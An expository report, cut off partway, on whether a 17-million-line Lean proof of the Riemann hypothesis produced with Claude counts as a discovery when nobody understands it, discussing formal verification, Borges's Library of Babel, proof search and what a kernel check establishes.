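# Whether a machine proof that nobody understands counts as a mathematical discovery

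## The question and the proof that made it pressing

A machine proof is a mathematical proof that a computer system has found, whether or not any person has read it. The question of whether such a proof can count as a discovery when nobody understands it became pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted only a four-page note with it instead of an ordinary paper.

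Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is a number greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function has real part exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. This implies that the count of primes up to any given size is never far from the count that a known formula predicts. Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", so much of number theory depended on a proof.

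Volunteers who unpacked Alpöge's archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (small results used to prove larger ones), with no comments explaining what any of it is for. Williams estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. The last theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Four more extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

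Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints much of the note, in which Alpöge writes that he believes he has, "working with Claude, discovered a proof". He says he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a much simplified version of the problem, and he found the place in the real problem that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He singles out Claude's suggestion for adapting an older argument, Stepanov's, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Stepanov's argument relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers offer no obvious counterpart to this. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of about √X theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function on one group over to another group, where X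 is the length of the sum over primes in question.

Alpöge, who has the best claim to have discovered the proof, can state the idea behind it. But according to Maier, Alpöge admits in the note that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### The missing paper

The note explained why there was no paper. The version Alpöge had drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he thought it wrong to post "some massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" (quoted in Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester said the length surprised him more than the claim itself.

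On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the number had been a joke. "I find big number extremely hilarious," he wrote, adding, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway." So he had worked from the Lean code to "lengthmaxx", internet slang for making something as long as possible.

Press accounts of the joke differ. In Taiwan, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised, stood by the proof, and said he had not made the pages up. By this account, Claude had produced text on that scale, including a first theorem explaining how the real numbers are ordered, and nobody could seriously have published it. Landymore gives the true length as 60,000 pages. That looks like a mix-up, because the Vietnamese report *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (VnExpress, 2026) ties that figure to an older joke of Alpöge's about a different project,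 on the Yang–Mills existence problem in mathematical physics. Alpöge's own words fit the Taiwanese account best, since a text has to exist before anyone can stretch it to an absurd length.

The page count doesn't show how long the argument has to be. VnExpress cites Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University, who explained that having an AI agent argue in Lean and then translate the result into ordinary language can make it ten times longer. Alpöge expects the argument to shrink enormously and intends to write it up, though he recalled that some theorems from his student days took almost ten years to get into print. A long delay would also postpone any prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the problem, but it won't consider an award until the solution has been in a qualifying publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

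The Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct within a day of its release, but two days later Maier wrote that "nobody, including the author, can explain the proof end to end".

### Theorems, proofs and formal proofs

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from things mathematicians already accept (axioms, definitions, earlier theorems) and reaches the statement by steps that never lead from a truth to a falsehood. For example, a mathematician can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

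Proofs in journals are like that line, only much longer. Mathematicians write them in prose mixed with symbols and leave out the steps they think a trained reader can fill in. Readers have to supply those steps themselves, and checking a major result this way usually takes other mathematicians months.

A formal proof has no such gaps. Its author writes it in a logical language in which every step must follow a fixed rule, so a program can check it. Nobody would want to do this by hand for a long argument, so people use proof assistants, which are software for writing and checking formal proofs. One of these is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first wrote as a debugging program and released as open-source code in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean became widely known among mathematicians in 2021, when Peter Scholze, one of the leading figures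 in the field, asked its users to check a complicated new proof, and they confirmed it.

In Lean, the statement about even numbers can look like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces four natural numbers. The second gives two labeled assumptions, that a is twice m and b is twice n. The third states the conclusion. The last line is the proof, which replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplies out the bracket using Lean's existing rule `Nat.mul_add`, making the two sides the same. Lean expands these instructions into a complete sequence of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step. Changing the conclusion to `2 * (m + m)` produces an error message.

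If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however the proof was produced, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to check their logic. But the word "even" occurs only in the theorem's name, and the kernel doesn't check its meaning. A human reader has to judge whether the third line accurately expresses "the sum is even". A result is therefore verified only when a checker has accepted the proof and somebody has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis predates the proof by more than a year. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how it entered Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain.

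### True, verified, known, understood

Someone who calls the Riemann hypothesis "settled" may mean any of four things. People ordinarily treat them as one because they usually happen at about the same time.

The hypothesis is true if the zeros lie where Riemann thought they did, whether or not anyone proves it. If Alpöge's proof is correct, the hypothesis was already true in 1859. Most number theorists had assumed it was true for decades without being able to prove it.

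People verify a proof with a checker and a formal statement, and they verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way over a day or so in November 2026.

Knowledge belongs to a person. Roughly, someone knows a theorem if it is true, they believe it, and their grounds for believing it are good enough. Philosophers disagree about what "good enough" requires, but the grounds need not be a proof that the person can give. A pupil who is told by a competent teacher that π is irrational surely knows it, though most pupils could not prove it. It is harder to say whether the output of a proof checker can also give someone good enough grounds.

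Understanding also belongs to a person, but it takes more than knowledge does. Anyone who has followed the description of the hypothesis above has some understanding of the statement. Understanding why it holds means grasping how a proof of it works, which a person can show by, for example, summarising the proof, repairing a damaged step or extending the method to a new case. This is easy with the even numbers. Both numbers contain a factor of 2 that can be taken out in front, and a reader who sees that can prove the same thing for multiples of 3 without help.

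Two other cases from 2026 involving the Riemann hypothesis show that a proof's being verified and its being understood are separate matters. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and that about eight hours after posting it Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Masullo could presumably explain his prose argument page by page, and experts could read it, but it was not verified. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis but had improved a related result along the way. Mathematicians had previously shown that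 at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the argument and wrote a short account of it for experts, and Claude also produced a version that a computer can check. This machine proof could be both checked and explained, so the difficulty in Alpöge's case does not come from the machine's involvement.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Torres reports that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. He ranked a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow as the most digested, then a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations, and last the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

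### Four claims about understanding

Many people responded to the Riemann proof by insisting that understanding is what matters in mathematics. Maier, for example, holds that mathematics consists of explanations others can build on as well as true statements. Such remarks are hard to disagree with, but they can mean at least four different things, some much easier to defend than others.

The mildest view is that mathematicians are after understanding and value proofs mainly for supplying it. Tao gave a version of this in a March 2026 interview, which Williams quotes. He said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection between distant areas found, in order to prove it. By this standard, the Lean proof could be flawless and still disappoint, though Williams thinks it is so far too long and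 rough for anyone to tell. Someone who holds only this view can congratulate Alpöge without reservation and still want a paper that explains the proof.

A stronger claim is that an argument no human being can follow is not a proof. On this view, the 17 million lines are very strong evidence for the Riemann hypothesis but do not prove it. The Lean and Mathlib communities plainly disagree, since they certified the lines as a proof while looking forward to the work that would explain the ideas in them. Length and obscurity don't matter if a proof is a sequence of steps that obey the rules, but they may disqualify an argument if a proof is a way for one person to show another that a statement must be true.

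One can also accept that it is a proof but hold that nobody knows the hypothesis is true until somebody understands why it is. This would be awkward for number theory. Yates writes that Alpöge's proof confirms an enormous amount of work that rested on the hypothesis, but if knowledge requires understanding, that work is still conditional for now. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, in a report for Quanta Magazine that Torres summarises, predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether they would then know that the hypothesis is true.

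The last claim is that a result may be proved and even known, but nobody has discovered it until somebody understands it. Alpöge's usage goes against this, since he wrote "discovered" in the same note in which he admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. So does usage in other sciences, where people often discover a thing before they understand it. Alexander Fleming, for example, discovered penicillin without knowing how it kills bacteria. A defender of the claim can answer that mathematics is different. Almost everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and if its truth surprised nobody, perhaps only the reason for it was left to discover.

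Someone can accept the claim about the goal without accepting any of the other three. The claim about proof implies the claim about knowledge only if a proof is the only way to come to know a theorem, which the pupil and the teacher make doubtful. Someone could also accept only the claim about discovery, and say that people now know the Riemann hypothesis is true though nobody has yet discovered why. None of the four claims specifies whose understanding would be enough, which could be one mathematician's, that of a group in which each member understands a part, or conceivably Claude's.

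The rest of this report tests the claims one by one, starting with the simplest case, in which a person or machine has written down a proof and nothing more has happened to it.

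## Borges's library: why being written down is not being discovered

Borges's 1941 story *The Library of Babel* imagines a world in which every proof has been written down but nothing more has been done with any of them. Its universe consists of hexagonal rooms full of books. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters per line, drawn from 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. The Library holds every possible book of this kind, with no duplicates, so it includes the true story of each reader's death, a faithful catalogue of the Library and thousands of false catalogues. When a librarian works this out, people are overjoyed, because the answer to every problem must be in some room. Centuries later, in the narrator's time, official searchers still make their rounds, but "no one expects to discover anything".

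Borges had tried out the idea in an essay, *La Biblioteca Total* ("The Total Library"), published in the magazine *Sur* in August 1939 while he was working in a small municipal library, according to The New York Sun's *A Universe of Books*. He traces the idea from Aristotle and Cicero to the German writer Kurd Lasswitz, whom he credits with reducing the alphabet to 25 symbols. Lasswitz used 100, as Basile (2018) points out in *Tar for Mortar*. Borges lists the proof of Fermat's theorem among the things the library would contain.

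That example was still an unsolved problem in 1939. Pierre de Fermat had claimed in the 1630s that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, but nobody could prove it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. It had a gap, which he repaired the next year with Richard Taylor. By Borges's rules, the library already held the final proof (with its formulas spelled out in words, and spread over several volumes if necessary), the 1993 version with the gap, and many versions with mistakes that nobody will ever notice. Yet nobody thinks that Wiles merely rediscovered a proof that Borges's librarians had already discovered.

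Lasswitz wanted people to produce the library by machine, and Borges remarks that this would eliminate intelligence. The arithmetic suggests otherwise.

### The number of books and the length of an address

Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters per line, for a total of 1,312,000 characters. With 25 choices for each character, there are 25^1,312,000 different books, or about 2 × 10^1,834,097. Brian Hayes, reviewing a book on the story's mathematics in American Scientist (2009), reports its author's estimate that our universe, packed solid with books, would hold about 10^84.

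The philosopher W. V. Quine thought the library's size was beside the point. In a passage quoted in Inframethodology's *The Artifice of Babel*, he notes that a long text can always continue in another volume, so the volumes can be as short as anyone likes. If everything is rewritten in Morse code and cut into strips of 17 characters, 2^17 = 131,072 strips are enough to make up any text. Shorter strips reduce the library further, until it has only two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash. Anyone who may reuse these two volumes can spell out every truth, so on this reckoning owning the complete library is no better than owning an alphabet.

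A reader who wants a particular book needs its address. In a tiny library where every book has two characters, we can number the symbols from 0 to 24, so that a is 0, b is 1 and c is 2. The book "cb" is then number 2 × 25 + 1 = 51. Dividing 51 by 25 gives 2 with remainder 1, which converts back to "cb". In the full library, the same scheme gives addresses with 1,312,000 places. Written in the library's own symbols, an address fills 410 pages and is word for word the book it locates, so a reader must write out the whole book to ask for it.

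A cleverer numbering would not help much. There are 25ⁿ texts of n characters, but only (25ⁿ − 1)/24 shorter texts. So at most about one book in 24 can have an address even one character shorter than the book, and only about one in 92 trillion can have an address ten or more characters shorter. Borges's librarians look for a book B that gives the position of book A, then a book C that gives the position of B, and so on. Since almost every address is as long as the book it leads to, these steps bring them no closer to finding A.

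Basile has built a working version of Borges's library, a website that offers every possible page of 3,200 characters. With 25 symbols there would be about 10^4,473 such pages, too many for any disk to store, so the site computes each page from its address on request. Visitors can find a page containing a given sentence by typing in the sentence. The site therefore already offers the crucial paragraph of every proof that will be published next year, but this helps nobody, because readers would have to know the paragraph already to find it.

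Some books do have short descriptions. One in the story consists of the letters MCV repeated from the first line to the last. "The first book containing a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is also a short description, and it picks out exactly one book if any such book exists. But to find that book, somebody, or something, would have to search the shelves and recognise a correct proof.

### A library that checks its books

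A computer can do the recognising. The usual starting point for mathematics is a list of axioms known as ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. They are assumptions about sets, and nearly everything in mathematical journals follows from them. The following program uses a proof checker to make a second library, containing only proofs:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each string s of n characters, in alphabetical order
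        if s is a valid proof from the ZFC axioms
            print s
```

The first line sets the string length, starting at one character. The second goes through the finitely many strings of that length. The third runs the proof checker on each string. If every line of the string is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the rules, the fourth prints the string, whose last line is the theorem. The program then moves on to the next string and never stops. With the checker written out in full, the program can fit in a few hundred lines.

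In principle, a program that works through all possible ZFC proofs eventually prints every theorem of ZFC, because every proof has finite length. If the axioms are true, it prints nothing false. But it can't report that a statement has no proof. The continuum hypothesis, for example, says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if it is consistent, neither proves nor disproves this hypothesis, so the program would run forever without printing a proof either way.

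Searching through every possible string is a hopeless way to find proofs. Suppose formal proofs use 30 symbols and the proof we want is 1,000 characters long, about a third of a page in Borges's format. There are 30^1,000, or about 10^1,477, strings of that length. A computer that had checked 10^18 strings a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were such a computer, together they would have checked about 4 × 10^115. That is enough to cover every string of up to 78 characters, which is less than one line of a book in the Library of Babel. Even the Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes more than 130 characters. If the 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis average 40 characters each, the number of strings of that length has about a billion digits.

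### The small part that people want

The program would not be much better if, instead of testing every string, it started from the axioms and applied the rules, so that it produced only theorems. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. They treat formal mathematics as a network in which each provable statement is a point, and each use of a rule links the statements it starts from to the one it yields. What they call the silliest example starts with a handful of theorems and, at each step, joins every pair from the step before with the word "and". From k theorems, this gives about k² after one step, k⁴ after two and k⁸ after three. Ten theorems grow to about 10^1,024 in ten steps, all of them true and none that anybody would want to read.

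Human mathematics, in their picture, is a thin "ribbon" running through this space. In a companion paper, *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the ribbon lies where definitions let people say a great deal briefly, much as place notation lets seven digits stand for a million strokes. They tested this on Mathlib by comparing the length of each item as written with its length after replacing every definition by its contents, down to Lean's basic terms. The typical written length stayed at around 50 to 120 words and symbols however many layers of definition lay underneath, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest item expanded to about 10^104 basic terms.

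Much of formal mathematics probably doesn't shrink like this. For example, a theorem might state that a long, randomly generated logical formula is false however its variables are set to "true" or "false". Most computer scientists believe that the shortest proofs of typical theorems of this kind amount to trying every case. If they're right, no clever definition would help.

People chose what to write in Mathlib, so the test mainly shows that people write compressible mathematics. It's weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics. Compression also isn't the same as importance. Aksenov and colleagues measure a statement's interest by comparing the length of its proof with the length of the statement, and they give a counterexample to their own measure. Some statements of the form "this system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols" are very short but have only enormously long proofs.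 They score extremely well, though few people would care about any one of them. Aksenov and colleagues also leave open, in a footnote, whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would belong to human mathematics if its shortest proof were 10^100 lines long. They write that their results are not sharp enough to require an answer.

Seventeen million lines is tiny by that standard, and there is some evidence that machine proofs could be much shorter than they are. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much repetition a formal proof could avoid by proving something once and reusing it, and how much of that repetition it does avoid. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible saving, and human research code 61%. The AI-written proofs had two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's, and a set of them about sphere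 packing achieved the smallest share of the possible saving. The measure counts only repetition, so it doesn't show whether a proof contains a good idea.

### What the proof-listing program lacks

Suppose the program could print all its proofs by tomorrow morning. Each would have passed a checker, and would count as verified once somebody confirmed what its last line says. Still, few people would say that all of mathematics had been discovered overnight, or credit the discovery to whoever typed in the program.

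Nothing in the printout has been discovered, and those who think discovery requires understanding can explain this by the fact that nobody understands it. But nobody has read it either, or knows which proofs are in it or where, or asked for any particular one. With all of these missing at once, we can't tell which of them matters, so it is better to put them back one at a time.

Suppose someone changes the program so that it prints only a proof whose last line is the Riemann hypothesis, and then stops. The next morning, that person finds one proof on the table. Nobody understands the proof any better than before, but it now seems natural to say that somebody has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is because someone had a question and could tell that this was the answer. That requirement is much weaker than understanding, but it is enough to explain why the complete printout was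 not a discovery.

Barkeshli and colleagues make a similar argument in their ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. One criterion is that the machine "selects a small number of its proposals as particularly interesting", and they write that these "are its discoveries". The machine must also have reasons for its choices, though these need not be in ordinary language, and could be an estimate of how much a theorem shortens other proofs. They also want independent checks on the selection, including evaluation by people. None of the ten criteria requires a person to follow the proof. The program that prints everything meets the criterion of producing verifiable proofs, but it completely fails the selection criterion.

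Some cases in the history of mathematics fit the weaker requirement. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole announced that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, and Cole certainly discovered the factors, though the multiplication doesn't show why they are those two numbers. The case is not decisive, because someone who insists on understanding can reply that a person who has done the multiplication has followed the whole proof, and that there is nothing more to understand.

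The "had the question" part of the weaker requirement is too strict, because people also discover things they weren't looking for. Someone leafing through the full printout might stop at a surprising theorem and see at once what it was good for, and that should count as a discovery. The requirement is also too generous, because a student who looks up a proof in a textbook has a question and recognises the answer. The student hasn't discovered anything, since other people had already found the proof. The requirement should therefore add that the finder is the first to find it.

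A harder objection is that the person who typed in the Riemann hypothesis did so little. Riemann supplied the question and the machine did the work, so it seems odd to honour someone for pressing a button. A defender of understanding will say this supports their view, because the button-presser contributed no mathematics. But someone who spends ten years inventing a search method fast enough to run on a real computer, and ends up with the same unreadable proof, deserves far more credit despite understanding the proof no better. The credit seems to follow the skill and labour that went into the search. If so, the fact that the button-presser achieved little is no evidence that discoverers must understand what they find. Alpöge contributed far more than the button-presser anyway, since he started from two ideas of his own.

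This leaves aside whether the person at the table knows the hypothesis is true when their only evidence is the checker's result. It also leaves aside Karl Popper's view that a book can contain knowledge even if nobody ever reads it.

### Litt's library, with guides

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, used Borges's image to make a different point. In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which also considers how good AI-written proofs are, he imagines a library containing all the theorems of ZFC, with guides who can explain them. Litt thinks mathematicians would set to work there at once, even though the theorems were already written down, because they want to understand mathematics.

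Litt's library is a good way to separate motives that ordinary research mixes together. Nobody there can be the first to prove a theorem, and nobody needs to wonder whether one is true. A mathematician who cared only about priority or certainty would have no reason to stay. If Litt is right that mathematicians would stay, they must want something else, and understanding is the obvious candidate.

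History offers some support for his prediction. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about which whole numbers leave square remainders, in 1796. He later found several more proofs, and other mathematicians have since brought the total to over two hundred. None of the later proofs made the theorem any more certain in practice. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly predict that mathematics will flourish in a future with immensely powerful AI, with the capacity of the human mind as the bottleneck, since "human mathematicians will always want to understand".

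The argument has limits even as an account of what mathematics is for. Litt is predicting how people would behave in an imaginary library, and mathematicians chose their work partly because they enjoy understanding things. An engineer might walk in, ask for one theorem, and leave. The visitors would also have to decide what to ask about, since most of the collection would be as dull as the theorems joined by "and". Barkeshli and colleagues raise this issue by imagining two groups of mathematicians who consult the same all-knowing oracle but can't talk to each other. They leave open whether the groups would end up with similar mathematics or drift apart for good. If the groups drifted apart, much of mathematics would consist of choosing among truths as well as understanding them.

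A visitor to Litt's library who follows a guide's explanation comes to understand the theorem, but this is learning rather than discovery, as when a student today follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Understanding a theorem therefore isn't enough to make someone its discoverer. The library doesn't show whether a discoverer must understand the theorem, because an explanation is always available there. The goal of mathematics doesn't settle that question either, since someone who digs for gold to get rich has still found gold even if none of it ever sells.

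Removing the guides from the library would test whether understanding is necessary. Visitors would then find only theorems and long formal proofs, each stamped to show that a machine had checked it. Someone who went in to ask about the Riemann hypothesis and came out with a 17-million-line proof would be in roughly the position number theorists have been in since 20 November 2026. On the weaker requirement, the discovery happened when that person picked out the right volume, while those who insist on understanding would say it has not happened yet. Both sides assume that the stamp is reliable, but without a guide to ask, the visitor would want to know exactly what it certifies.

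## What a machine check establishes

In the library without guides, a stamp on a proof would mean that a proof checker's kernel had accepted it. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding the theorem, because the kernel checks each step only by comparing symbols.

Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that about a hundred years ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Anyone can check such a list by looking back for the two entries, even without knowing what the statements mean. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written this way.

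Lean uses the same idea in a different form. It treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and compares this with the statement the author claims to have proved. Here is an example small enough to follow by hand:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) : P → R :=
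  fun p => h2 (h1 p)
```

P, Q and R can be any three statements. The assumption h1 turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, and h2 turns a proof of Q into a proof of R. The proof, on the last line, takes any proof p of P and applies h1 and then h2. The kernel checks that p is a proof of P, which h1 needs, so `h1 p` is a proof of Q. Since h2 needs a proof of Q, `h2 (h1 p)` is a proof of R, as the second line requires. If h1 and h2 were swapped, the check would fail at `h2 p`, because h2 needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

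Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, it can use the statement in later proofs without rechecking the proof. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code, and Alpöge's archive consists of about 819,000 separate jobs, most of them small. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks on the archive, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's own, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, or about 10,000 lines a second.

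Length matters far more to human readers than to a kernel. Someone who misjudges one line in 10,000 will misjudge about 1,700 lines in a proof of 17 million. A kernel applies the same rules to every line, and its errors usually come from a flaw in the program that only certain unusual constructions trigger. A long proof has more places for such constructions, but the risk of error grows much more slowly than it does for a tired reader. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), the software engineer Adam Langley takes the strong position that, at least in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct. His main caveat about size is practical, since a sufficiently complicated proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory.

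### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what users must still trust after the strictest check it recommends. They must trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that the statement contains no mistakes. They must also trust the checking tool and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the tool builds the proof so that hostile code can do no harm. The manual recommends this check for any proof that may be "malicious", a category in which it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Alpöge's proof therefore belongs in that category even if readers trust Alpöge.

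Users also accept some axioms. Lean has three standard ones: `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can add others, even the theorem to be proved. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any use of `sorry`. Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

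Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, reduced such concerns to four questions in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), eight days before Alpöge's release. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as criteria when they certified the Riemann proof on 21 November.

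### Getting the statement right

Buzzard illustrates a faulty statement with an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's name for the natural numbers. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition compiles anyway, because defining a statement does not assert that it is true. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that the Lean proof Anthropic released in 2026 avoids the problem by assuming that a, b and c are greater than 0.

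Buzzard's mistake would be discovered as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, since false statements have no proofs. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved. Suppose someone tries to repair the definition by adding a condition on a, but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is true only because it no longer applies to anything. Any kernel will accept a one-line proof of it, still under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

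This difference helps with statements that are too long for anyone to check comfortably. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups (26 exceptional entries in the list). He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a slip had put the wrong group in the list, a real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a slip that let extra groups into the list could leave the theorem provable.

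Sometimes the formal statement is fine and the mistake is in what people write about it. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's formal statement takes only a few lines:

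```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here s is any complex number at which the zeta function is zero. The next condition excludes the well-understood zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on; ℕ starts at 0, so the list begins at −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. The last line is the claim that the real part of s is 1/2.

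A reader who follows this still depends on the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is elsewhere in Mathlib. There is good evidence for that definition, because Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem that suitable arithmetic progressions contain infinitely many primes, and a faulty definition would probably have got in the way. Experts in Lean and number theory also vetted the statement, according to the communities, and its authors wrote it when there was no proof that could have influenced its wording. Few famous problems have such a well-supported Lean statement. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

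### Building the proof and matching it to the statement

Very large proofs are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

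The Riemann archive is larger still, but by the next day dozens of people had compiled it and produced the same export file, a plain record of the whole proof that other kernels can read. A hardware fault is also an unlikely explanation for the result, since the same fault would have had to occur on dozens of machines.

A proof can compile and still prove the wrong statement. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a file could end with a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something else. To rule this out, community members wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement. They used two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. Both found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies,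 so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function.

The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland compared both it and the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions with their intended formal statements, and found that they all match.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

A kernel bug is serious if it allows a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept any statement, including the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Researchers found several such bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026.

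Patrick Hulin found one such flaw with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile program could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel, and comparator was not affected. A few days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof, although it was wrong.

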